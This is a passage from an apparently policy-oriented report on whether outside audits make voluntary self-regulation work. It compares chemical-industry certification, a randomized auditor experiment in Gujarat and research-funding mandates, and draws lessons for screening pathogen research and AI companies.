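These results can both be right. An explosion kills a company's own workers and destroys its equipment, so managers have reason to use good advice on preventing one. They have less reason to prevent toxic emissions, which mostly hurt the neighbours. If research institutions behave similarly, self-screening should do better at preventing laboratory accidents, which endanger the people doing the work, than at preventing misuse by strangers.

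In 2002 the industry association announced that members would need certification from outside auditors. Quality Digest gives several reasons, including the programme's poor recognition among outsiders and calls for independent oversight. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. The change is close to an ideal test of adding an audit, because the programme already existed, the date was fixed and thousands of American chemical plants did not belong to the programme.

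*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It allowed for possible existing differences between firms that chose to join and those that didn't. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) applied a similar method to 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

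Two studies with reasonable comparison groups detected no effect from outside audits, which is enough to doubt that audits alone improve a voluntary programme. The studies may have missed an effect, especially on accidents, which are rare and therefore hard to study.

There are several possible reasons. The auditors certified that a company had a management system, with goals, plans and reviews, but didn't require it to reach any particular level of emissions, so a firm could be certified while its factory still polluted heavily. The law had also come to require much of what the programme did. Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25% did by 2002, so certification may have checked many things that companies already had to do. In certification schemes of this kind, the company also usually chooses and pays the auditor.

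King and Lenox had proposed that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can judge each firm's performance. They contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which inspects power plants itself. Twice it gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. Self-regulation was easier for nuclear operators because they were few and competed little on price. Certification brought outsiders into Responsible Care, but they did not measure firms' performance.

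### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether auditors do better work when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Their experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's most polluting factories have had to submit an annual audit. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

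Under the ordinary system, each plant hired its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. The gap suggested that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

For two years, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 randomly chosen plants. They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other 240 plants stayed under the existing rules.

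Under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors, 29% of readings falsely put pollution within the legal limit. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, but 59% were above it when the measurements were repeated. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would look compliant but still plausible.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to around five. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the same year and reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. Some readings still clustered just below the limit.

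Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

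The regulator was already imposing those penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten, but it lacked information it could trust. Adding honest audits where plants already face penalties is quite different from adding them to a programme like Responsible Care, which had never expelled anyone.

The new rules greatly reduced false reporting but didn't significantly change the proportion of plants that submitted an audit. That proportion was 70% in both years, compared with 74% and then 64% under the old rules. An official who measured compliance by counting reports would therefore have missed the improvement.

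The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because every factory in the group got all of it. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't assign them at random. They also doubt that some parts would work alone. An auditor with a fixed fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements, and an auditor who faces repeat measurements may still be lenient if the factory decides whether to hire him again.

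Random assignment and the central fund are the easiest parts to apply to research screening. The six AI companies that promised to engage auditors by 31 December 2026 haven't publicly settled who will pay them. If a shared fund paid the auditors and an outside body assigned them, they would have no incentive to please the companies they audit. Repeating the measurements is harder in AI because few people have the necessary access and skill, but a second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests.

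### Which firms keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked why some organisations keep a promise to police themselves while others do not. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities made these promises under a federal scheme that reduced penalties for those that disclosed their own violations and promised to look for more.

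Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to keep promises made without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

The finding about threats seems to support the crowding-out argument, that outside pressure weakens people's own reasons for behaving well, but it also has a simpler explanation. Firms that volunteer without being threatened probably meant to improve anyway, while those that sign up under threat may only want the threat to go away. The study can't fully separate these explanations because firms chose whether to make promises and regulators chose which firms to watch. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of firms' good intentions but can't replace enforcement.

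NIH's threat in 2013 appears to have worked, perhaps because scientists could escape it only by complying. A scientist whose grant NIH had delayed had to deposit the paper to get the money, whereas a factory facing punishment could ease the pressure by promising to do better. If so, a government that wants universities or AI companies to screen their work would do better to penalize missing or bad screening than refusal to sign a pledge.

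The finding about poor compliers complicates any plan to start with voluntary screening and then see who needs more. Institutions with bad records were the least likely to improve on their own, and they are a regulator's main concern. Auditing laboratories and suppliers that have already failed a check would be a good first use of a limited budget.

### Checking a filing and checking a judgement

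Compliance improved most where checking was easy. A computer can tell whether a paper is in an archive, and an editor can tell whether a trial has a registration number, but no computer can judge whether a virologist was right to say that her experiment was unlikely to make a virus more dangerous. NIH's funding condition raised the share of papers that were archived from 19% to 75%. A similar condition could raise the share of projects with a signed risk assessment by as much while the assessments themselves remained careless.

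Some screening decisions have a right answer. In Gujarat, engineering colleges checked auditors by repeating their measurements. Disguised test orders can check DNA suppliers in much the same way, so a version of that reform would be fairly simple to run for them.

Judgements about pathogen research and AI models need a different kind of check, such as having a second group of experts assess a random sample of projects without seeing the first group's answers. Honest experts disagree, so someone would first have to measure how often. Suppose two independent panels disagree about 12 of the same 100 projects. A university whose answers differ from a panel's in 15 cases out of 100 is probably making reasonable decisions. If its answers differ in 40 cases, and it nearly always rates the work as safer, an auditor should ask it to explain the difference.

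| Element added | Change in compliance | Strength of design | Similarity to research screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding requirement (NIH, 2008) | Deposits rose from 19% to about 56% within months | Moderate: a sudden jump, but new tools arrived too | High for paperwork, low for judging risk |
| Delayed grant payments (NIH, 2013) | Monthly deposits rose 54%, then settled 37% above the 2012 level | Moderate: includes a backlog of old papers | High for paperwork, low for judging risk |
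| Ethics review before funding (Stanford) | All 41 proposals reviewed; 58% of surveyed researchers said it influenced their design | Weak: self-reports and no comparison group | High |
| Journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials (2005) | Registered trials rose 73% in about five months | Moderate: a clear deadline, but a recent scandal | Medium: the same researchers, an easier task |
| Legal duty to report trial results, with fines unused | 41% on time, 64% eventually | Weak: no good comparison group | Medium |
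| Outside certification (Responsible Care, 2005) | No detectable change in emissions or accidents | Fairly strong: members compared with other plants over time | Medium: companies managing their own hazards |
| Independent, rechecked auditors (Gujarat) | False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and pollution fell | Strong: random assignment | High for DNA test orders, lower for expert judgements |
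| Close surveillance by regulators (Short and Toffel) | Firms more likely to keep promises to police themselves | Moderate: many facilities, but nothing assigned at random | Medium |
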